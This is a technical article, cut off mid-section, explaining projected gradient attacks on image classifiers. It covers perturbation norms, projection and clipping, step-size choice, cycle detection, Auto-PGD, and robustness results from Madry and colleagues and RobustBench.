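# Projected gradient attacks under constrained perturbation sets

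## Adversarial examples, perturbation sets and the projected gradient loop

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which can misclassify a photograph after changes to its pixel values that are too small for a person to notice. A projected gradient attack is a standard way of finding such changes. It moves the input slightly in a direction that raises the model's error, brings the result back within the limits if it falls outside them, and repeats. The limits can take many forms, such as a maximum change for each pixel, a maximum total change across all pixels, or a restriction on how much brightness can be moved from one place to another. The method for bringing the input back within the limits, and the computation it requires, depend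 on which form is used.

### Origins

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen class while every pixel stayed in its valid range. For every sample on every network they studied, they found such a change, and it was barely visible. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while accuracy was still 51% under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable.

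Security researchers had reached the constrained version of the problem at about the same time. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared at a 2013 conference, describes an attacker who knows the classifier completely, follows its gradient, and must stay within a maximum distance of the original sample. When a step goes too far, the algorithm projects the sample back onto the boundary of the permitted region. The researchers tried it on a detector that identifies malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, whereas adding one is easy, so they let the attack raise counts but never lower them. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get past a linear detector almost every time.

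Yu (2021), in the lecture notes *Projected Gradient*, traces projected gradient descent (PGD) to work by Goldstein in 1964 and by Levitin and Polyak in 1966. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual way to test neural networks against such attacks and to train networks that resist them.

### The attacker's problem

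An evaluation has to begin with a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker here has white-box knowledge, meaning access to the full model and all its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients through it. This assumption is generous to the attacker, but it follows an old rule of cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. If a model has no usable gradient, as with decision trees, an attacker can run the same algorithm on a differentiable substitute, as the survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes.

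Write $x$ for the original input, $y$ for its correct label, $f$ for the model and $\delta$ for the perturbation, meaning the change that the attacker adds. A loss function $L$ measures how wrong the model's output is. The attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(f(x+\delta),\, y),$$

where the perturbation set $S$ contains every change the attacker may make. Without $S$ the problem would be trivial, since one could replace a picture of a ship with a picture of a dog. For images, $S$ nearly always includes the condition that $x+\delta$ lies in the image box, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. This version of the attack is untargeted, because any wrong answer will do. A targeted attacker picks a particular wrong label and minimises the loss for that label instead.

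The most common limits on a perturbation's size use a norm, which measures how large a list of numbers is. For example, an image with three pixels might have the perturbation $\delta = (0.6, -0.3, 0.2)$.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change: 0.6.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: $\sqrt{0.36+0.09+0.04} = 0.7$.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes: $0.6+0.3+0.2 = 1.1$.

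A limit $\varepsilon$ on the ℓ∞ norm lets every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. The same limit on the ℓ1 norm applies to the total change, which the attacker can concentrate on one pixel or spread over thousands. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a well-defined exercise, arguing that a model that fails under such limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too.

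### The loop

PGD attacks the problem as follows.

1. Start from $\delta = 0$ or from a random point in $S$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the model.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$ uphill.
4. Project the result back onto $S$.
5. Record the new point if it is the best so far, and return to step 2 until the iterations run out.

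In symbols, the update is

$$\delta^{t+1} = P_S\big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\, s(\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta^{t}), y))\big),$$

where $P_S$ is the projection and $s$ turns the gradient into a direction. The choice of $s$ usually follows the norm. Under an ℓ∞ limit it keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so that every pixel moves by the same amount (a single such step from the original image is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM). Under an ℓ2 limit it rescales the gradient to length 1. A fairly typical recent configuration, from *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), has 20 steps of a quarter of the ℓ∞ limit each, a random start and three restarts, with the worst result kept for each image.

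Leaving out step 5 has spoiled real evaluations. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last point on the path, even when an earlier point had fooled the model and the last one did not. Implementations of nominally the same attack can also differ a good deal. SecML-Torch's tutorial *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* used three versions of PGD, with the same limit, step size and number of steps, to try to make a classifier label five images "dog". Two versions succeeded on all five images, and the third succeeded on one. Five images are too few to evaluate a model, but a difference this large is reason enough to check the code.

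The projection in step 4 has an exact definition. The Euclidean projection of a point $v$ onto $S$ is the point of $S$ closest to $v$ in straight-line distance:

$$P_S(v) = \arg\min_{z \in S} \|z - v\|_2 .$$

Projection leaves a point in $S$ where it is and moves a point outside $S$ to the boundary. At least one closest point exists whenever $S$ is non-empty and closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. The closest point is unique for every $v$ if and only if $S$ is also convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two points of $S$ lies inside it. Yu credits this result to Bunt in 1934 and Motzkin in 1935. The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits all give convex sets, which remain convex when intersected with the image box. A rule that lets the attacker change only one pixel gives a non-convex set, and the proposal $(0.4, 0.4)$ is equally close to the permitted points $(0.4, 0)$ and $(0, 0.4)$.

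Shortening each step so that it stays inside the set can fail where projection works, as a small example from Yu shows. The problem is to minimise $\frac{1}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ over non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and the solution is $(\frac{1}{2}, \frac{1}{2})$. From $(1,0)$, a gradient descent step of size $\eta$ leads to $(1-\eta, 0)$. These numbers no longer add up to 1, however small $\eta$ is, so a method that only accepts steps inside the set never moves. Projection takes the same point to $(1-\eta/2,\, \eta/2)$, which is closer to the solution. However, each projection is itself a constrained optimisation problem, and the attack has to solve one at every step.

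### Limits that separate and limits that couple

For some sets, that inner problem takes very little computation. An element-wise box gives each coordinate its own interval $[a_i, b_i]$, and the squared distance to $v$ is a sum with one term per coordinate, so each coordinate can be solved separately. Clipping gives the closest point by leaving values inside their intervals unchanged and moving the others to the nearer end. An ℓ∞ limit is a box, and it is still a box after adding the image range, which makes the interval for pixel $i$ run from $\max(-\varepsilon, -x_i)$ to $\min(\varepsilon, 1-x_i)$.

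When pixels share a limit, the projected change to each pixel can depend on the changes proposed for the others. Suppose the gradient step proposes the three-pixel perturbation $(0.6, -0.3, 0.2)$, and ignore the image range. With a limit of 0.25 on each pixel, clipping gives $(0.25, -0.25, 0.2)$. With a total ℓ1 budget of 0.5, the closest permitted point is $(0.4, -0.1, 0)$. The projection subtracts 0.2 from every magnitude, stopping at zero. If the first pixel's proposed change rises to 0.8 and the other two stay the same, the clipped result does not change, but the ℓ1 projection becomes $(0.5, 0, 0)$ because the amount subtracted rises to 0.3, which reduces the second pixel's change to zero.

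For projected gradient attacks, the most important difference between limits is whether they are separable or coupled. One can enforce a separable limit on each coordinate independently. Under a coupled limit, the right value for one coordinate depends on the others, so the projection must find a quantity that they share. This can still take little computation. The ℓ2 ball couples its coordinates, but its projection only multiplies the whole perturbation by one number. With a limit of 0.35, the vector above, whose length is 0.7, shrinks by half. Combining limits requires care. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, showed that projecting onto an ℓ1 ball and then clipping to the image range does not in general give the closest point that satisfies both limits.

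"Distributional cap" is a grouping name, not an established term, for several of the limits that go beyond a plain box. It covers limits on how change is spread over coordinates or inputs, and limits that refer to a distribution of natural values.

- A limit on shared mass fixes the total change over all coordinates, sometimes with a ceiling on what any one coordinate may take, as in the attacks that Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested.
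- A limit on transport cost, which Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed for images, charges for pixel mass by how far it moves, so that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is cheap even where it changes pixel values drastically.
- A limit on the data-set average bounds the mean change over many inputs, and the attacker can spend more on one image by spending less on another.
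- A quantile limit keeps each feature within the range that most natural inputs occupy, much as Biggio and colleagues held every keyword count to at most 100, close to the 95th percentile in their PDF files.

These limits share a name but differ in what they couple. Quantile limits form an ordinary box once the quantiles are computed, so they bound each coordinate separately. Limits on shared mass and transport cost couple the pixels within an image, and limits on a data-set average couple whole images to one another.

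### What a failed attack proves

Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the altered input through the model and seeing the wrong answer. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness, because a neural network's loss is not concave in the input. If the loss were smooth and concave and $S$ were convex, PGD would be guaranteed to approach the maximum. With plain gradient steps of a suitable size, the remaining gap after $t$ steps would be at most $\beta D^2/2t$, where $\beta$ bounds how quickly the gradient can change and $D$ is the distance from the starting point to the best one. For a smooth loss that isn't concave, the guarantee in Yu's notes is only that the steps shrink towards zero, and the loop may stop at a local maximum or on a plateau while a point with much higher loss lies elsewhere in $S$.

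Biggio and colleagues ran into this in their PDF experiments. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade than the other classifiers because their output was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the attack stopped after a few iterations. Adding a term that pulled the sample towards known harmless files gave the attack a gradient to follow and made evasion much more frequent. Pintor and colleagues suggest checking for this kind of failure by removing the size limit. The permitted set then contains images of every class, so an attack that still fails must be stuck. Passing the check rules out this fault but does not show that the model is robust.

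Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers with a stronger set of attacks. In all but two cases they measured less robustness than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Random trials are no substitute for a directed search. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs one time in a billion.

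### Measuring attacks, and training against them

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Any real attack can miss adversarial examples, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one; a lower bound requires a mathematical proof. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high value may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that readers cannot tell which from the number alone.

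Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack turns into errors. In one experiment by Shirian and colleagues, a standard network classified 9,497 of 10,000 test images correctly, and an ℓ1 attack turned 96.04% of those into errors. About 376 of the 10,000 images were still classified correctly, so the robust accuracy was roughly 3.8%. When an evaluation uses several attacks, it should combine their results image by image. If one attack breaks half the images and another breaks the other half, each alone leaves a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can try both reduces it to zero.

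Adversarial training puts the attack to use in building the model. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the trainer chooses the parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big],$$

so that an attack generates altered inputs throughout training and the model learns from those. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained a small digit classifier on adversarial examples, with some benefit. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) judged the approach impractical at that time, because each round of training contained an expensive constrained optimisation. The same difficulty returns with every new perturbation set. An evaluator can afford a slow projection on a thousand test images, but a trainer has to repeat it for every step of every attack, on every batch of data.

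## An equal limit on every pixel: PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The most studied perturbation set allows each coordinate, meaning each number in the input, to change by at most $\varepsilon$, so $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$ for all $i$. A handwritten digit from the MNIST data set has 28 × 28 = 784 coordinates, and a small colour image from CIFAR-10, which covers ten kinds of object, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Because the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the best step and the projection are both easy to work out by hand.

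### The sign step

Close to the current input, the loss is roughly a linear function of the change. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Then

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

The attacker can maximize each term of the sum separately. The term $g_i\delta_i$ can't exceed $\varepsilon|g_i|$, and it reaches that value when $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$. The best change is therefore $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$.

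Suppose three coordinates have gradients of 0.02, −0.5 and 0.1. The second affects the loss 25 times as much as the first, but all three move by the full $\varepsilon$. Each coordinate has its own limit, so moving one less would not let the others move further.

This single step is FGSM, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced along with an explanation of why it works. The rise in loss is a sum over all coordinates, so thousands of changes, each too small to see, can add up to a large effect. If neural networks behave almost linearly, one step should be enough to fool them. In one test, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

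### From one step to many

If the loss were exactly linear, FGSM would find the best perturbation and further steps would not improve it. In a real network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so a coordinate that should increase at first may need to decrease later. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the best adversarial example.

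The basic iterative method starts from the original image and takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputing the gradient before each step and clipping after it. Kurakin and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They also showed altered images to a classifier through a phone camera, and many still fooled it.

PGD, as Mądry and colleagues used it, starts from a random point in the box instead. The attack library CleverHans implements both methods with the same code, differing only in whether the random start is on. With a random start, each run can end at a different point, so it is worth running the attack more than once.

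### Why clipping is exact

A perturbed image must also keep every pixel value within the valid range. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, write this condition and the perturbation limit separately, then project onto the domain that satisfies both. When the limit is equal for every pixel, that domain is a box, so clipping each coordinate to its own interval gives the exact projection.

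Take one coordinate with the value 3/255, a limit of 8/255 and a step of 2/255. The limit alone would allow −5/255 to 11/255, and the image range cuts this to 0 to 11/255. In units of 1/255:

- If the gradient stays positive, the value goes 3, 5, 7, 9, 11. The next step proposes 13, and clipping returns it to 11.
- If the gradient stays negative, the value goes 3, 1, and then the step proposes −1, which clipping turns into 0.

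This coordinate can rise by 8 levels but fall by only 3. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the clipping rule of the basic iterative method as one expression, on a scale of 0 to 255:

$$\min\{255,\; x+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x-\varepsilon,\; x'\}\},$$

where $x'$ is the proposed value. For the proposal −1, the inner part is the largest of 0, −5 and −1, which is 0. The outer part is then the smallest of 255, 11 and 0, which is also 0.

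An implementation can also clip twice, once to the interval that the limit allows and once to the image range, in either order. A proposed value of −9 becomes −5 and then 0 if the limit is applied first, or 0 immediately if the image range is applied first. The two intervals always overlap because both contain the original value, and clipping a number to two overlapping intervals in turn gives the same result as clipping it once to their overlap.

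After clipping, the sign step still reaches the point that raises the linear approximation the most among all points within $\alpha$ of the current value and inside the permitted interval.

### The ℓ2 ball and the image range

An ℓ2 limit changes both the step and the projection. For a linear loss, the best step is now the gradient rescaled to the step length. With the gradients above (0.02, −0.5 and 0.1), a step of length 1 is roughly (0.04, −0.98, 0.20), so the second coordinate gets nearly all the change. The projection multiplies the whole perturbation by $\min(1, \varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2)$, in the notation of *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2023).

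Rescaling projects exactly onto the ball and clipping projects exactly onto the image box, but doing one after the other is not guaranteed to project exactly onto their intersection. For example, suppose an image has two coordinates, (0.7, 0.2), the ℓ2 limit is 0.5 and the proposed perturbation is (0.8, 0.6). The first coordinate can rise by 0.3 before it reaches 1.

| Method | Result | Distance from the proposal |
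|---|---|---|
| Rescale, then clip | (0.30, 0.30) | 0.583 |
| Clip, then rescale | (0.22, 0.45) | 0.596 |
| Exact projection | (0.30, 0.40) | 0.539 |

Rescaling first halves both changes to (0.4, 0.3), and clipping then cuts the first to 0.3. The result has a length of 0.42, below the limit of 0.5. The second coordinate could be larger once the first is clipped, but rescaling has already shrunk it. Clipping first makes the first coordinate too small instead, because rescaling then shrinks it from 0.3, where it should have stayed.

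The exact method multiplies the proposal by a common factor and then clips the result. The factor is the one that makes the final length 0.5, which here is two thirds. Finding it takes a search over one number, because it depends on which coordinates end up clipped.

Both shortcuts return permitted perturbations, so any adversarial example they produce is genuine. However, the search takes a different step from the one in the theory and may leave part of the budget unused. CleverHans applies the same sequence, first the norm limit and then the pixel range, for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, but the result is always the exact projection only for ℓ∞. Croce and Hein showed that the ℓ1 ball has the same problem.

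### The experiments of Mądry and colleagues

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to resist this attack if training solved the min-max problem directly, with PGD as the inner maximiser. They used the following settings.

- **MNIST:** The limit was 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the attack took 40 steps of 0.01. The network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units.
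- **CIFAR-10:** The limit was 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the attack took 7 steps of 2. They used a residual network (ResNet) and a version of it with layers ten times as wide.

The limit for digits is nearly ten times the limit for photographs, which is about 0.03 on the same scale. Digits can still be recognised under this larger limit because their pixels are mostly pure black or white. Once the limit exceeds 0.5, however, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can recover the label.

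Without adversarial training, the MNIST network classified 99.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 6.4% after FGSM. The adversarially trained networks did much better:

| Attack | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
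| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

Attacks with more steps and more restarts kept finding errors that weaker attacks had missed. On CIFAR-10, evaluating with FGSM alone would have overstated robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

FGSM was also a poor substitute for PGD in training. At large limits, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle the narrow range of changes that FGSM makes but had no resistance to PGD. When trained against PGD, the smallest MNIST networks assigned every image to the same class, while larger ones learned to classify images and resist the attack. Earlier studies had disagreed about how size affects robustness in networks without adversarial training. Gupta and colleagues later tested such networks, checking their attacks for known failures, and again found that larger networks were more robust.

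### Many starts, similar losses

Since the loss is not concave, the result of PGD could in principle depend heavily on where it starts. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each data set, ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image, and continued every run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers.

The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box, and the directions to their end points were close to perpendicular. The loss dipped between two end points but stayed well above its value at a random point. So the box appears to contain a great many separate peaks of similar height, and it matters little which one the attack climbs.

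From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD does. A network that withstands PGD would then withstand every such "first-order" attack, so they called PGD a universal first-order adversary. They allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist where gradient methods would rarely find them. In the 2017 abstract, they described a guarantee that "would protect against any adversary". They narrowed this in the 2018 conference version to "a well-defined class of adversaries".

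Ten images are a small sample, and restarts that reach similar losses can still produce different classifications. If an image is close to the decision boundary, a slightly higher loss can change how the network classifies it. That would explain why 20 restarts lowered the MNIST network's accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% even though the losses hardly varied.

### How the claim held up against stronger attacks

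In *mnist challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) released a model trained in the same way as the MNIST network and invited anyone to lower its accuracy under the 0.3 limit. One run of 100-step PGD reduced accuracy to 92.52%, and 50 restarts reduced it to 89.62%. The best entry before submissions closed in 2022 reached 88.00%. On 10,000 images, that attack found 162 more errors than PGD with restarts and 452 more than a single run.

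Several of the stronger entries still used gradients, but with a different loss or better starting points. One of them, PGD with a more varied initialisation, reached 88.13%. Square Attack reached 88.25% using random search without gradients, so gradients were not necessary to beat PGD with 50 restarts.

The CIFAR-10 result has held up about as well. The RobustBench leaderboard tests models with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks, which includes Square Attack and versions of PGD with adaptive steps. It lists the model of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% accuracy under attack, 1.8 points below their figure for 20-step PGD. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) likewise puts the usual gap between 40-step PGD and AutoAttack at about one point.

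The gap is wider for models that contain an operation with unhelpful gradients. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) takes adversarially trained networks and adds an operator that suppresses small variations in their internal features. Its best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 78.21% under PGD with 50 steps and 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack that replaces the operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowered this to 73.10%, which RobustBench lists as the best known figure. The same network without the operator has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so the apparent improvement disappeared.

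A more extreme case on the leaderboard is a network that uses k-winners-take-all, an unusual activation rule that keeps only the largest activations in a layer. Its accuracy fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack and one restart of adaptive PGD.

The conjecture is therefore a good approximation for PGD-trained networks with informative gradients, provided the evaluator uses restarts. It does not extend to defences that make the gradient misleading, where it is most important to check PGD results with another method.

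### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

According to RobustBench, the best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 was 73.71% in April 2026. An ordinarily trained network on the same list scores 0.0%. The leading model is from Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024. They trained it on 300 million synthetic images against PGD with 10 steps of 2/255, and it classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly. All 98 models on the list date from 2024 or earlier, so the record did not change in 2025.

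Some papers report figures above 73.71%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names the MeanSparse model as the most robust, at 75.28%, which is its AutoAttack score before the adapted attack lowered it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% under a new attack protocol. Wang replaced the last layer of the leading network with one that compares an image's features to a typical example of each class. Wang acknowledges that the new layer obscures gradients, so the evaluation attacks smoother substitutes for it and adds Square Attack. Because an adapted attack lowered MeanSparse's score, I would not put this number ahead of 73.71% until other groups have attacked the model.

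Smaller models and those trained with less compute are well behind. "Fast" adversarial training replaces the multi-step attack with one that takes much less compute, but it risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses robustness to stronger attacks during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a safeguard that prevented this in all four CIFAR-10 runs, whereas the method without it had failed about half the time. The resulting ResNet-18, a fairly small network, reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, several points above the much wider network of 2017.

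Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images. Bunzel calculates that the 98 leaderboard models average 87.49%, compared with 99.50% for the best standard model. Part of that difference comes from the choice of network, but an average gap of 7.6 points remained when Bunzel matched architectures as closely as possible.

Scaling up current methods is unlikely to bring robust accuracy close to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that it would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. In a small study, people scored only about 90% on attacked images. The attack had changed roughly a tenth of those images so much that the original label no longer fitted, even though no coordinate had moved by more than 8/255.

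## Step sizes: from a fixed step to Auto-PGD

On a box, clipping gives the exact projection and the sign of the gradient gives the best direction, but the attacker still has to choose how far to move at each step. A poor choice weakens the attack and makes the model look more robust than it is.

### Steps that are too small or too large

With a sign step of size $\alpha$, a coordinate can move at most $\alpha T$ in $T$ iterations. It needs $\varepsilon/\alpha$ steps to move from its original value to an end of its interval, and twice as many to cross the whole interval. If $\alpha$ is too small, the attack ends before the coordinate can cover these distances.

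*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) examines why PGD had looked weaker than FGSM on two cybersecurity data sets, even though PGD is a refinement of FGSM. Its ten steps of 0.01 could move a feature by at most 0.1, whereas FGSM moves every feature to its limit in one step. Across five step sizes from 0.005 to 0.10, PGD grew stronger with each increase and overtook FGSM at 0.05.

A step of $2\varepsilon$ takes a coordinate from anywhere in its interval to the far end or beyond, and clipping leaves it at that end. Each step therefore ends at a corner of the box, and a coordinate whose gradient changes sign jumps to the opposite face, skipping the points in between. Croce and Hein (2020) compare PGD with this step size to an informed random search.

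Step sizes between these extremes limit the attack's precision. If a coordinate starts at 0, the loss peaks at 2.5/255 and the step is 2/255, the coordinate moves to 2/255 and then alternates between 4/255 and 2/255, never settling at the peak. A plain gradient step would shrink as the slope flattened, but a sign step always moves the coordinate the same distance. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rewrites $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$ as $(\alpha/|g_i|)\,g_i$, which is a gradient step with step size $\alpha/|g_i|$. The gradient approaches zero near a peak, so this step size grows when it should shrink.

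The usual settings differ a good deal in how far they let a coordinate travel:

| Setting | Step | Iterations | Maximum travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon/T$ rule | $\varepsilon/T$ | $T$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | $\varepsilon/30$ | 40 | $1.33\varepsilon$ |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | $\varepsilon/4$ | 7 | $1.75\varepsilon$ |
| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | $\varepsilon/4$ | 20 | $5\varepsilon$ |

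The $\varepsilon/T$ rule is convenient because an attack starting from the original image can't exceed the limit. However, a coordinate reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. With ten steps, one step in the wrong direction leaves the coordinate at $0.8\varepsilon$. The larger step sizes let a coordinate change direction and still reach the limit.

Adding iterations does not make up for a badly chosen step size. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few iterations with any fixed step size except an extremely small one, which gave no better final results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength.

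### Why a fixed step leads in circles

A run with a fixed sign step can visit only a finite number of points, so it must eventually return to an earlier one. If it starts from the original image with a step of $\varepsilon/4$, each coordinate of the perturbation has nine possible values between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, plus a few more where the image range cuts its interval short. A CIFAR-10 image has about $9^{3072}$ combinations of these values, far too many to guarantee a repeat within a practical number of steps. Repeats happen much sooner than that because so many coordinates end up at their limits.

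An example with two coordinates shows how. Let the limit be 8 and the step 2, and suppose the loss rises towards the point (12, 3), which lies outside the box. The run goes

$$(0,0),\ (2,2),\ (4,4),\ (6,2),\ (8,4),\ (8,2),\ (8,4),\ (8,2),\ \dots$$

Once the first coordinate reaches 8, every step moves it to 10 and clipping returns it to 8. The best permitted point is (8, 3), but the attack can only alternate between (8, 2) and (8, 4).

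Once a run returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same loop, because the model, loss, step size and projection are fixed and the next point depends only on the current one. A random start does not change this, since it affects only where the run begins. With momentum, the next point also depends on the previous move, so returning to an earlier point does not guarantee repetition. The same is true if the step size changes or the model behaves randomly.

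### Stopping at the first repeat

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, used this fact to save computation. After each step, their program checks whether the perturbed image fools the model, and records a success if it does. Otherwise it compares the new perturbation with the earlier ones from the same run, and stops with a failure if it finds a match. Further iterations would only repeat perturbations that have already failed to fool the model, so stopping leaves the measured robust accuracy unchanged.

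Storing every perturbation would use a lot of memory, so the program stores a short fingerprint of each one instead. It takes the dot product of the perturbation with a random vector and hashes the result. Two different perturbations could in principle share a fingerprint and end a run too early, but the measured accuracy was identical to ordinary PGD's on all 12 models that Doldo and colleagues tested.

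The models came from RobustBench. The perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ was 4/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The step size was $\varepsilon/4$, and the attack ran for at most 1,000 iterations per image.

| Data set | Reduction in iterations, by model |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.7%, 89.9%, 90.8%, 91.0%, 91.8% |
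| CIFAR-100 | 1.7%, 1.7%, 95.6%, 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.8%, 95.4%, 96.4% |

The ordinary PGD runs also stopped as soon as they fooled the model, so the whole saving comes from detecting cycles. Successful attacks took a median of only two or three iterations on every model, so images that resisted the attack used nearly all the computation. On the four CIFAR models with savings above 95%, the attack on the median resistant image started repeating within 33 to 40 iterations. On the two CIFAR-100 models with almost no saving, it ran for all 1,000 iterations without a repeat. Even there, checking for cycles added at most 2% to the running time. The saving is smaller for shorter attacks, but with a maximum of 100 iterations it was still 20% to 60% for several models.

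The time saved can be used for restarts. Doldo and colleagues allowed up to 500 iterations per image and restarted the attack from a new random point whenever it detected a cycle. On seven CIFAR models, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points compared with stopping at the first cycle. That fits the earlier finding that PGD reaches similar losses from most starting points.

### Auto-PGD

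Another remedy is to change the step size during the run. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with very large steps to explore the whole set, then halves the step size when progress slows. Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance except the number of iterations $N$, which the attacker chooses.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it moves in the direction of the sign of the gradient, as ordinary PGD does. From the first step on, it records the point with the highest loss so far, including the starting point.

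**Momentum.** Each later iteration has two parts:

$$u^{t+1} = P_S\big(\delta^t + \alpha_t\, s(g^t)\big),$$

$$\delta^{t+1} = P_S\big(\delta^t + 0.75\,(u^{t+1}-\delta^t) + 0.25\,(\delta^t-\delta^{t-1})\big).$$

Here $g^t$ is the gradient at the current point and $u^{t+1}$ is the point that ordinary PGD would move to. Auto-PGD moves three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move. For example, suppose a coordinate with a limit of 8 and a step of 16 has just moved from −6 to −2. If its gradient is positive, ordinary PGD would send it to 8, while Auto-PGD sends it to $-2 + 0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 4 = 6.5$. So even with a step of $2\varepsilon$, the iterates need not be corners of the box. The second projection is necessary because momentum can carry a coordinate past its limit.

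**Checkpoints.** The algorithm considers halving the step only at certain iterations, $w_j = \lceil p_j N \rceil$. The fraction $p_j$ is the sum of the first $j$ periods, where $d_i$ is the length of period $i$ as a share of the run. The first period has $d_1 = 0.22$, and the later ones follow

$$d_{i+1} = \max\{0.06,\; d_i - 0.03\}.$$

Each period is shorter than the last by 3% of the run, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first period gives the attack time to explore, and the shorter later periods allow the step size to change more often. If the step halves at every checkpoint, it shrinks from $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/64$ by iteration 93.

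**When to halve.** At a checkpoint, either of two conditions is enough.

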